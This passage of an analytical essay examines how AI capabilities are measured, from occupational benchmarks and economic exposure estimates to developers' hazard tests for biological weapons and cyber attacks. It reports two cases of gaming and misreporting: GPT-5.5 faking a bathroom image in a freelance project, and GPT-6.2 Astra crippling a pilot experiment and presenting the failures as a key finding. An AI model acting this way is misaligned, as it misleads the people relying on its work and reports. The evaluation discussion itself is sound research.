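EconEvals generates queries for the missing activities. The language model GPT-5-mini plays a worker in the occupation and answers an interviewer's questions about how much time a chatbot could save on a task. The procedure first tries to write a query that would justify the largest possible saving, then tries smaller savings if it fails. Another model checks that a worker in that job would plausibly ask the query and that the query contains everything needed to answer it. Asking a model to invent queries directly had produced poor ones.

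A language model also judges the answers. It compares each one with an answer from OpenAI's o3-mini and rates it much better, better, the same, worse or much worse. Wan and colleagues tested ten models on 226 benchmarks of 50 queries each, leaving out some expensive frontier models to save money. The scores are relative to o3-mini, so they rank the models but do not show whether any of the answers would be good enough for an employer.

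The generated queries are a passable substitute for the real ones. On the 20 activities that had both, rankings of the ten models on generated and real queries had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. The models' answers varied widely in quality on activities that involve instructing or advising people, but all three record-keeping activities were among those with the least variation. Someone choosing a model to maintain an inventory might therefore do just as well with the cheapest of the ten.

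Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has better data. GDPval tests agents that use tools over many steps, and its tasks require finished work, such as a legal brief, whereas EconEvals tasks are more likely to involve helping with the legal research. EconEvals also estimates how much working time current models could save, without relying on these benchmark scores.

### Most tests concern programming

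Because O*NET is public, researchers can use it to find which kinds of work existing tests neglect. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. They had GPT-5 match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to O*NET's occupations and skills. Human annotators checked 90 of the assignments and agreed with about nine in ten.

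Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put that field at only 7.6% of US employment. Wan and colleagues, citing the same study, give 3.5% of jobs, but the imbalance is large on either figure. Other fields had little coverage even though much of their work is digital. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%. The tests also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and mostly leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

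Wang and colleagues think that convenience explains the focus on programming, as Raji and colleagues found with GLUE. A program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas it may take a year to learn whether a manager's reorganisation plan worked. They partly defend the bias on the grounds that better software can speed up work in many other fields. Still, progress on agent benchmarks is mostly progress on programming rather than on work in general.

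Adding similar tasks does little to broaden a benchmark's coverage of occupations. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks but covers 8.7% of the occupational domains. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 47.8%, and no other benchmark in the study covered more. These percentages equal 2 and 11 of O*NET's 23 job families, which suggests that a family counts as covered if it contains even one test task. If so, even GDPval's figure overstates its coverage.

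Two newer projects fill some of the gaps. One is GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks written by Snorkel AI, which Zeinali and colleagues describe alongside their GDPval results. It adds 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers, bringing the combined total to 80. Its tasks take experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and come with a median of six reference files instead of one. But GDPWorks averages only about 2.3 tasks per occupation, and Zeinali and colleagues do not treat it as a weighted sample of the economy.

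Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, covered a broad range of occupations by testing knowledge instead of finished work. For each occupation they listed trusted websites, such as those of regulators and licensing bodies, and used a pipeline of language models to turn documents from those sites into questions. One asks what concentration of anaesthetic gas a vet should allow in the air during surgery on a large animal. The 480 questions span 116 occupations, including manual ones that GDPval's digital rule excludes. GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% of the questions correctly, but none of those for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. With about four questions per occupation, a score of zero is weak evidence about any one job. A high score would not show that a model could do the physical parts of a job either, such as bending sheet metal.

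### Does the list bound the domain?

To build a test from an inventory, an evaluator first picks a task statement and then picks an instance of it, such as one particular software repair. The first choice is easy because O*NET lists and rates every statement. Nobody has a list of the instances, so the second choice brings back much of the open-endedness that the inventory was supposed to remove.

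Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of the routine instances of a task and 40% of the difficult ones. It scores about 90% on that task if nine in ten test instances are routine, and about 68% if half are. When the task makes up a fifth of the occupation's work, the choice of mix moves the occupation's overall score by 4.4 points, more than the gap between the law firm's estimate of 0.74 and its break-even rate of 0.70. If the test writers make the same choice on every task, the overall score moves by 22 points.

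GDPval leaves this choice to its professionals. They wrote requests based on their own past work, presumably work they remembered and could share, and other experts rated how representative each request was. Those ratings are sensible evidence, but no instance had a known chance of selection, so the margin-of-error formula that worked for the firm's register cannot be used to generalize from GDPval's tasks to an occupation. EconEvals does start from records, but those records cover only people who decided to ask a chatbot for help, and the queries it generates start from cases where a chatbot would help most.

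Some work isn't on the list. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort benchmark tasks into occupations, it could not place 8% of them. In real use, Wan and colleagues' 143 activities account for 31.3% of the Claude usage that could be matched to O*NET activities but only 27.4% of all Claude usage, so roughly an eighth of usage had no match. Part of that eighth is probably private chat, and part reflects differences between O*NET releases, so it overstates the missing work. But the law firm's decision would have changed once unlisted contracts passed about 7% of the total, and these estimates are about that size. O*NET also describes the US labour market as it is now. Some people may already spend much of their day checking an AI agent's work in jobs whose task statements predate such agents.

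Evaluators then narrow the domain further because they need tasks they can hand over and grade. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out physical work, talking to other people, tacit knowledge, personal data and proprietary software. Apart from inherent limits such as physical work, Wan and colleagues name privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles to saving more time with chatbots. GDPval also gives the model the full context in the request, but a professional often has to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the scores fell.

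Concierges qualify as a digital occupation, and their GDPval tasks include preparing travel itineraries. GLM 5.2 won or tied about 96% of its comparisons in the category that contains concierges and recreation workers, the highest rate of any category. This result does not show that the model could run a hotel lobby.

The best defense of O*NET is that other people can check and add to a public list, even an imperfect one, which they cannot do with "all tasks". Wang and colleagues could show that management had too few tests only because they had a list of occupations to compare against. Snorkel AI could identify 36 occupations missing from GDPval, and Zeinali and colleagues could change GDPval's weights without asking OpenAI, because the tasks and the occupation codes are public. By contrast, nobody can calculate what fraction of general capability a test leaves out.

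This reply is right about the statements on the list and is a good reason to prefer an occupational test to a vague claim of generality, but it is much weaker on the particular tasks chosen to represent each statement. An audit against O*NET would show that GDPval has some tasks for software developers, but not whether those tasks are harder or easier than a typical week's work. Publishing tasks also lets AI developers train on them. Zeinali and colleagues found no sign that the models they tested had copied the experts' files, but they could not rule out that three of the five had been trained on GDPval tasks.

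Employers can supply part of what O*NET lacks because they keep records of specific instances of the work. The law firm could check its register against O*NET's tasks for lawyers to find kinds of work the register misses, such as advice that partners give by telephone, then draw the test items from its own files. An evaluator who wanted to do the same for every lawyer in the country would need thousands of firms to open confidential records. So far, public tests have had to rely on material from volunteers, paid experts and language models.

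## From task scores to jobs and the economy

An employer with a perfect test of every task in a job would still not know how many people to hire for it. Suppose the law firm uses the model for first reviews of some contracts and wants to know whether it can recruit fewer junior lawyers next year. Its test gave a success rate, but staffing depends on hours. To convert the success rate into hours, the firm has to know how much time the model's drafts save, how much of a junior lawyer's job is such work, how long people spend checking and correcting the drafts, and how often they use the model.

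### From a success rate to a staffing plan

These quantities combine in a simple formula:

share of working time saved = s × u × (g − c).

The share of working time that a model saves in a job is s × u × (g − c), where s is the task's share of the job, u is the share of those tasks on which people use the model, g is the fraction of the task's time that a draft saves, and c is the fraction that checking and repairs add back. Suppose first reviews fill a quarter of a junior's week, and juniors use the model for half of them. If a draft saves 60% of the time a review takes, and checking and repairs add back 40%, the saving is 0.25 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.025, or one hour in a 40-hour week. A firm with 20 juniors would save the equivalent of half a full-time post.

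A better model that raised g to 0.7 would save an hour and a half. Halving the checking time would save two hours with the same model.

A firm may also run out of people who can check. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into producing a first version and judging whether it is correct. If software can check a fraction m of the output, and people have V hours for the rest, which would take L hours to check in full, then

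share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/L,

up to a maximum of 1. In Gan's example, software can check 20% and people have half the hours they need, so 60% gets checked. If AI doubles the volume of drafts, the figure falls to 40%.

Gan's model also applies to training. If junior lawyers learn to judge contracts by writing reviews, a firm that gives the reviews to an AI system will eventually have fewer senior lawyers able to check them, but the shortage will appear only when those juniors would have become senior. Gan notes that this prediction is untested. Testing the AI system's reviews could not reveal the problem, because it depends on what the juniors learn.

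### How much time chatbots could save

EconEvals estimates g for nearly every task in O*NET. The resulting measure, called exposure, is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, not a forecast of job losses. As with their test queries, Wan and colleagues had a language model play a worker. This time it broke each task into steps and gave the usual time for each. It then read a chatbot's answer to a relevant request and estimated how much time such a chatbot would save on each step. The researchers ran this three times per task and took the median.

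For one programming task, the simulated worker listed eight steps. One was an hour spent designing a workflow diagram, of which the chatbot would save 25 minutes. The steps take 290 minutes in total and the chatbot saves 115, or 40%, before the procedure drops steps it classifies as irrelevant. The list includes a review by colleagues but no step for checking the chatbot's work, so c may be too low.

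Wan and colleagues count a time saving of at least 25% as substantial. By that standard, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. An older kind of estimate, in which a language model rates each task against a fixed list of AI capabilities, gives 68.7%. Taking restaurant reservations illustrates one cause of the difference. The older method gave a saving of 80–100% on this task, while the step-by-step method gave no more than 25%, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's waiting list does little to help.

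The step-by-step estimates are easier to criticise, which is an advantage, but they are still one language model's guesses about the work of people it is imitating, and nobody timed actual workers.

Of the 7,159 tasks with substantial predicted savings, 79.4% had little or no recorded use on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Wan and colleagues put a task in this group if it accounts for less than 0.0025% of Claude's work-related traffic, or one conversation in 40,000. The figure probably overstates the gap between predicted savings and use, because tasks in a rare occupation could fall below that threshold even if everyone in the occupation used Claude daily, and people may also be using other chatbots. However, polling by Epoch AI also suggests that most people who use AI at work use it for only part of a task.

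Predicted savings can be low because of different obstacles, which call for different decisions. A chatbot cannot do physical work, and the need for live interaction or real-time monitoring also limits the savings on many tasks. But an employer or a regulator could remove some of the privacy and software obstacles. Someone planning a training programme would want to know which kind of obstacle protects a job, since a worker whose tasks are safe only because the company has not yet connected its database has much less time to retrain than one whose work is physical.

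Employment data do not yet show clearly how AI exposure affects jobs. Gan reports a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% after late 2022, relative to other workers. But Gan reports that the link between AI exposure and hiring shrinks sharply once researchers account for remote work. In Gan's own data, employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations heavy in first-version work in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. A government that looked only at recent figures could easily attribute to AI a trend that began a decade earlier.

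### Tests of whole projects

While exposure concerns steps within a task, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI can complete a whole paid project. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

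The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in late 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current model would probably score higher than 15.8%.

The Center for AI Safety, which created the test with the company Scale AI, also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked the new models correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and detecting this required opening the 3D model. A correct ranking is enough for someone choosing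 between two models, but an employer deciding whether to stop commissioning people needs an accurate pass rate.

Even an accurate success rate leaves out the cost of the failures. The Center allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5. If every attempt used the full amount, each successful project would cost about $950 in computing, while the median project is worth $200, according to Scale AI. Many attempts presumably cost much less than the cap. But a client would still have to find the one deliverable in six that was good enough, and might need to hire a freelancer to do that well.

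The length of a project is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) do not fall as human working time rises. Models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music. An employer therefore cannot assume AI will take over a job's short tasks first.

Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran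 a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget, which limits how much text they can generate, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, so a reader who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than one without it.

In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI, Epoch's own measure of general capability.

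The October test slightly understates what AI can do because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task. They removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 68%. An organisation that drops each task once AI can do it will keep seeing low scores until AI can do every task.

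A model's average score on a test can also be higher than its pass rate, because the average includes partial credit. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional workflows, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the workflows.

These results are compatible with the exposure estimates. A chatbot that saves a designer a third of the time on a project counts toward exposure, but the same model fails on the RLI if it cannot finish the project alone. Exposure is the more relevant measure for deciding whether to buy chatbots for existing staff, and the RLI is more relevant for deciding whether to replace freelancers.

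### Adding up the economy

A finance ministry cares about all these tasks at once. The best-known way of adding them up comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

The share weights each task by its fraction of total costs. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.1% less. Adding up these savings across all affected tasks gives the formula.

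Acemoglu put the share of tasks affected over ten years at about 4.6%. This came from an estimate that AI could help with roughly 20% of tasks, of which it would be profitable to automate 23% within the decade. The average cost saving was about 14.4%, because labour costs would fall by about 27% on the affected tasks and labour makes up a little over half of the costs. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

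a gain of 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Counting the extra investment that would follow, Acemoglu's forecast for the rise in GDP is 0.9–1.6% over the decade, as Wan and colleagues report it.

If firms found it worthwhile to automate every task in Acemoglu's exposed group, AI would affect 20% of tasks and the gain would be 0.20 × 0.144 = 2.9%. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the judgement that only 23% of that work would be worth automating. That judgement is about costs and adoption, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

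Later estimates vary widely. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), used the same formula with other inputs and reached a median of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly what Acemoglu expects over ten years. Wan and colleagues' data allow a cruder update. About 38% of O*NET tasks have substantial predicted savings, and about 8% also show noticeable use on Claude. With Acemoglu's 14.4% saving, the first share gives 5.5% and the second 1.1%. Neither figure is a forecast, because this method counts every task equally and treats adoption as all or nothing, but the fivefold gap shows how much the result depends on whether people use the tools.

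Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could enable GDP growth of 10–20% a year. Acemoglu's formula can't produce that with any inputs, because it is an approximation for small changes. If AI halved the cost of every task, the formula would give a gain of 50%, but the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%. The formula also assumes today's mix of work and leaves out new products and faster research. Much of the disagreement between Acemoglu and Amodei is therefore about whether this kind of accounting applies.

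### A general number again

The same sum works for test scores. Take a model's score S on each occupation, weight it by the occupation's share w of all wages, and add up:

G = Σ w·S, summed over every occupation.

This has the same form as Hernández-Orallo's formula, with the set of tasks taken from O*NET and the weights from wage data. Anyone who accepts bounded measures for single occupations can therefore add them up into one figure per model for the whole economy.

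Zeinali and colleagues have nearly done this with GDPval. If a model's output wins or ties against the expert's, they credit the model with the hours the expert spent multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and with nothing otherwise. They average the results using their GDP-based weights, which gives GLM 5.2 a score of $74.19 per task. That figure summarises performance across many kinds of work, so it fits the definition of a general capability number.

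This is a problem for claim (c), that a general number adds nothing useful once evaluators have measured each domain. A ministry setting its budget has a decision to make and a bounded task domain, but that domain is all paid work. Following the reply to the critics would therefore mean using the kind of general figure it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Defenders can answer that G is an index of value, not a measure of ability. Consumer price indices work this way. Statisticians weight prices by what households spend, and governments use the result to adjust pensions, but nobody thinks the index measures a hidden property that all the prices share.

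This answer is correct about what G measures at a given moment. Suppose drafting documents accounts for 10% of an economy's costs, and a model halves the cost of drafting. The index is 5%. Once everyone uses the model and buys as much drafting as before, drafting makes up only about 5% of costs, so the same halving gives an index of 2.6% under the new weights. The index has fallen although the model has not changed, so it cannot measure the model's ability.

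The choice of weights also depends on the purpose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing a benchmark's fields by share of GDP or from O*NET. They want to track frontier models, so their 206 tasks cover fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leave out government and real estate. A model could improve on their benchmark while barely raising an index weighted by wages.

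The answer fails once somebody uses the index to fill a gap or to forecast. GDPval leaves out most occupations, so anyone who wants a figure for the whole economy must either leave the rest out too or assume that scores in the tested occupations are evidence about the others. A ministry planning ten years ahead has the same difficulty with tasks that don't exist yet. Acemoglu's 4.6% also depended on a prediction of what future systems would do cheaply. Each case requires treating success on some tasks as evidence about success on others, an assumption that people who test for ability make openly. A forecaster could avoid it by projecting each task from its own past scores, but most O*NET tasks have none.

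The defence therefore holds for valuing today's models on today's work, which is useful, but not for forecasting. Such a valuation also leaves out anything nobody pays for. For example, the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent would add almost nothing to a model's score on an index weighted by wages.

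## Tests for specific hazards

Almost nobody pays for help with making a nerve agent, so a developer has to test separately whether its model could provide such help. The large AI companies do this under safety frameworks, published policies that commit them to specific precautions once a model could contribute to specific kinds of severe harm. These frameworks are the closest current practice to the proposal that people should rely on bounded measures alone, because each test covers one hazard, has a consequence attached, and doesn't require judging how capable the model is in general.

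### From a scenario to a safeguard

A framework starts with a scenario of harm, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree making and releasing a known virus. The next step is to identify what stops such people today, because that determines which capability is worth measuring. If the main obstacle is a lack of expert guidance, a model that provides it removes that obstacle, but a better chatbot changes much less if the obstacle is getting hold of materials.

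Nobody can directly measure a model's ability to help novices build a weapon, because doing so would mean coaching them through building a real one. Developers instead use stand-in tests, such as virology questions or a laboratory plan that experts mark for errors. They also set a capability threshold, a stated level at which they must take a stated action, usually a safeguard. Anthropic, for instance, uses classifiers, programs that monitor conversations as they happen and can block dangerous ones.

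Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with that model in April, defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold (CB-1) if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use an existing kind of weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. The novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) concerns helping more capable groups, such as teams with expert backing, produce something far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the known-weapons threshold, and in September 2026 it judged the same of Claude Mythos 5.1. It has not yet judged that any model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

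OpenAI's framework grades cyber capability as High or Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. The rating did not prevent a public release because the threshold only requires safeguards.

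A developer doesn't have to be sure that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $20 million and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $2 billion of damage on average. If the safeguards worked perfectly, they would be worth buying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeded $20 million/$2 billion, or 1%. Hazard tests are therefore most useful for ruling a danger out, and an uncertain result is a reason to add safeguards. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the known-weapons threshold, and it applied classifiers to Mythos Preview anyway.

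If Anthropic will protect every strong model against known-weapons misuse regardless of its test scores, the scores are no longer decision-relevant. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since it writes in its card that it may examine a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. The tests for novel weapons now matter more, and they are also harder to design.

### How Anthropic put numbers on its thresholds

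The tests of Mythos Preview were meant to find the most the model could do, not its average performance. Testers used versions without its usual refusals, gave them search tools, and for the automated tests reported the best score from several snapshots taken during training. They measured the model's help against what people could do with 2023 tools. An employer should compare a model with staff who already use chatbots, but a hazard test needs a fixed baseline, because otherwise each new model will look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

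| Test | Threshold | Result that would count as notable | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Known weapons | Median of 2 or more | Median of 2 |
| Biologists use the model to plan a demanding virology procedure, marked for 18 critical failures | Known weapons | Fewer than 1.8 failures on average | 4.3 |
| Two long virology tasks | Known weapons | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
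| Virology questions with images | Known weapons | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.574 |
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Novel weapons | A third of experts, and at least three, give a 4 | No expert gave a 4 |
| Biologists use the model to write a catastrophe scenario | Novel weapons | One credible plan that owes much to the model | None |
| Analysing and designing genetic sequences | Novel weapons | Better than 75% of human specialists; better than the best of them | Passed the lower bar only |

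On the known-weapons tests, the model beat the experts' average on short questions by a wide margin and did worst where people had to produce a complete plan. The planning test used small samples, with twelve biologists working with Mythos Preview, ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six with the internet alone. Biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The earlier group had four days instead of three, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the higher failure count with the newer model suggests that groups of ten are too small to reliably distinguish successive models.

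Chemistry gets much less attention. All the automated tests concern biology, and the card's evidence on chemical weapons comes from two specialists who tried to get harmful help from the model. A reader who sees one rating for chemical and biological weapons could easily assume that Anthropic tested both equally.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Even a perfect written plan has to be carried out, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novices could do this with and without chatbots. In summer 2025 the team, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

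In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The end product was a harmless virus that laboratories use in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

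Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). Yet the researchers had picked models that scored well on biology benchmarks, on which leading models outperform experts.

Some details help explain the gap. On one task that required choosing the right genetic material, the chatbots often gave wrong answers. Their users first requested supplies sooner than the other group, but asked for the correct supplies no more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavy chatbot users did no better at growing cells than light users. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

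Chatbots may still have helped people in the trial. Among chatbot users, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of participants without chatbots, and chatbot users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

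The trial was also too small, given how few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish them, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a government that would act on a doubling. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that change would require more than 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

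Good evidence of this kind also arrives late. The trial ended in August 2025, the paper came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview seven weeks after that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The figures could also overstate the real-world risk, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone with a real plan would have to obtain.

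### When every puzzle is solved

Cyber tests need no laboratory, so evaluators can run them on each new model. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges from security competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic uses 35 of them. In April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 on each of ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

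The 350 straight successes show that the model almost never fails on those 35 puzzles. They are weaker evidence about other puzzles. Even if the 35 were a random sample of all such challenges, which they aren't, a clean sweep would be compatible with failing on up to about 8% of the rest. More importantly, a much stronger model would also score 100%. A test that exists to rule out a danger works only while models fail it, and after that the developer has to find a harder one or assume the danger is present. (Anthropic reports the same problem with the tasks it once used to rule out automated AI research.)

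Tests on real software stay useful longer, but they can contain fewer problems than they appear to. Anthropic gave each of its models 250 attempts to turn any of 50 groups of crashes from an old version of Firefox into a working attack. Almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs from the test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been choosing them as the best candidates and failing to exploit them, and that it tried others once they were gone.

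Test results also depend on the software used with a model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When Booz Allen paired Sonnet 5 with an inexpensive extra program, the ranking no longer held. A safety rating applies to a model with the tools used in the test, and an attacker can use better ones.

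### A hardened network

Evaluators have moved from puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack from first access to a set goal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its range "The Last Ones". It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulated network was small and weakly defended. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warned that models might soon saturate passive ranges like this and recommended tests in which defenders fight back.

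The AI Security Institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many recommended defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both of those OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11, taking 42.6 hours and $429. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the range to hold for much longer.

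The pass rate no longer distinguishes these two models, but time and cost still do, so the range still has some value. For an attacker with a limited budget, a drop in cost from $429 to $168 may matter as much as a higher pass rate.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were 78%, a run like that would happen only about 5% of the time. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because the institute ran all twelve attempts on the same one. The conditions also favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones: the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

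The institute says the result supports OpenAI's rating of the models as Critical. It fits the second half of OpenAI's definition fairly well, since the models found their own way into a hardened target without human help. It is much weaker evidence for the first half, which concerns many critical systems in the real world. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to testing the first half, because its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, but none in the top tier, Elite. (GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the three lower tiers, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models.) Someone disputing the Critical rating could point to the Elite result. But wrongly dismissing a Critical rating would do much more harm than wrongly accepting one, so OpenAI is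 right to act on the evidence it has.

A capability rating also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. The institute tested the models with them off, but the danger to the public depends on how easily someone can get around the safeguards, which requires a separate test.

Even so, the result reached decision-makers. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that frontier AI changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. A result like this gives a hospital's IT department reason to install security updates sooner, which an average over many kinds of task could hardly have done.

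### Seeing a step change coming

Tests for novel weapons have a less definite end point than network tests do. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but distrusts the method. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the scores rise with each release, that Anthropic then decides they are not yet high enough, and that nobody outside the company knows what score would be. Some model will eventually overcome the weaknesses that hold the others back, and he is not convinced that these tests would give advance warning.

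The results Mowshowitz quotes from the 5.2 card show why the choice of measure matters. Teams of experts used the model to write research plans, and no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer might therefore have had to act if it had tied its threshold to time saved, but not if it had tied it to feasibility.

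The threshold has shifted as well. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already crossed the novel-weapons threshold if "significant help" was read very literally, since they make researchers generally more productive. It said it meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold but called this a much less clear judgement than before, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, Anthropic was describing the threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The newer wording is probably better, because a threshold that a good search engine could cross would be useless. Still, it is uncomfortable for a company to clarify a limit in the lenient direction as its own models approach it.

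Defenders of the approach can answer that developers don't rely only on fixed tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic led more than a dozen specialists through a structured exercise, probing the model at every stage from first ideas to a finished weapon. They found weaknesses that a multiple-choice score would not have shown, such as a preference for over-complicated plans and a tendency to elaborate on a bad idea instead of questioning it. If a later model stopped making these mistakes, an expert working with it might well notice, even without a test for the change. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups to examine as they saw fit.

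Expert ratings cover part of the gap because experts can spot an unexpected improvement in a field they know. But one of Anthropic's evaluators cautioned that the model may seem most helpful to people who can't recognise its errors. The ratings are also opinions, which is hard to avoid once models have saturated the scored tests. Anthropic says its judgements increasingly rest on subjective assessments instead of easily interpreted results.

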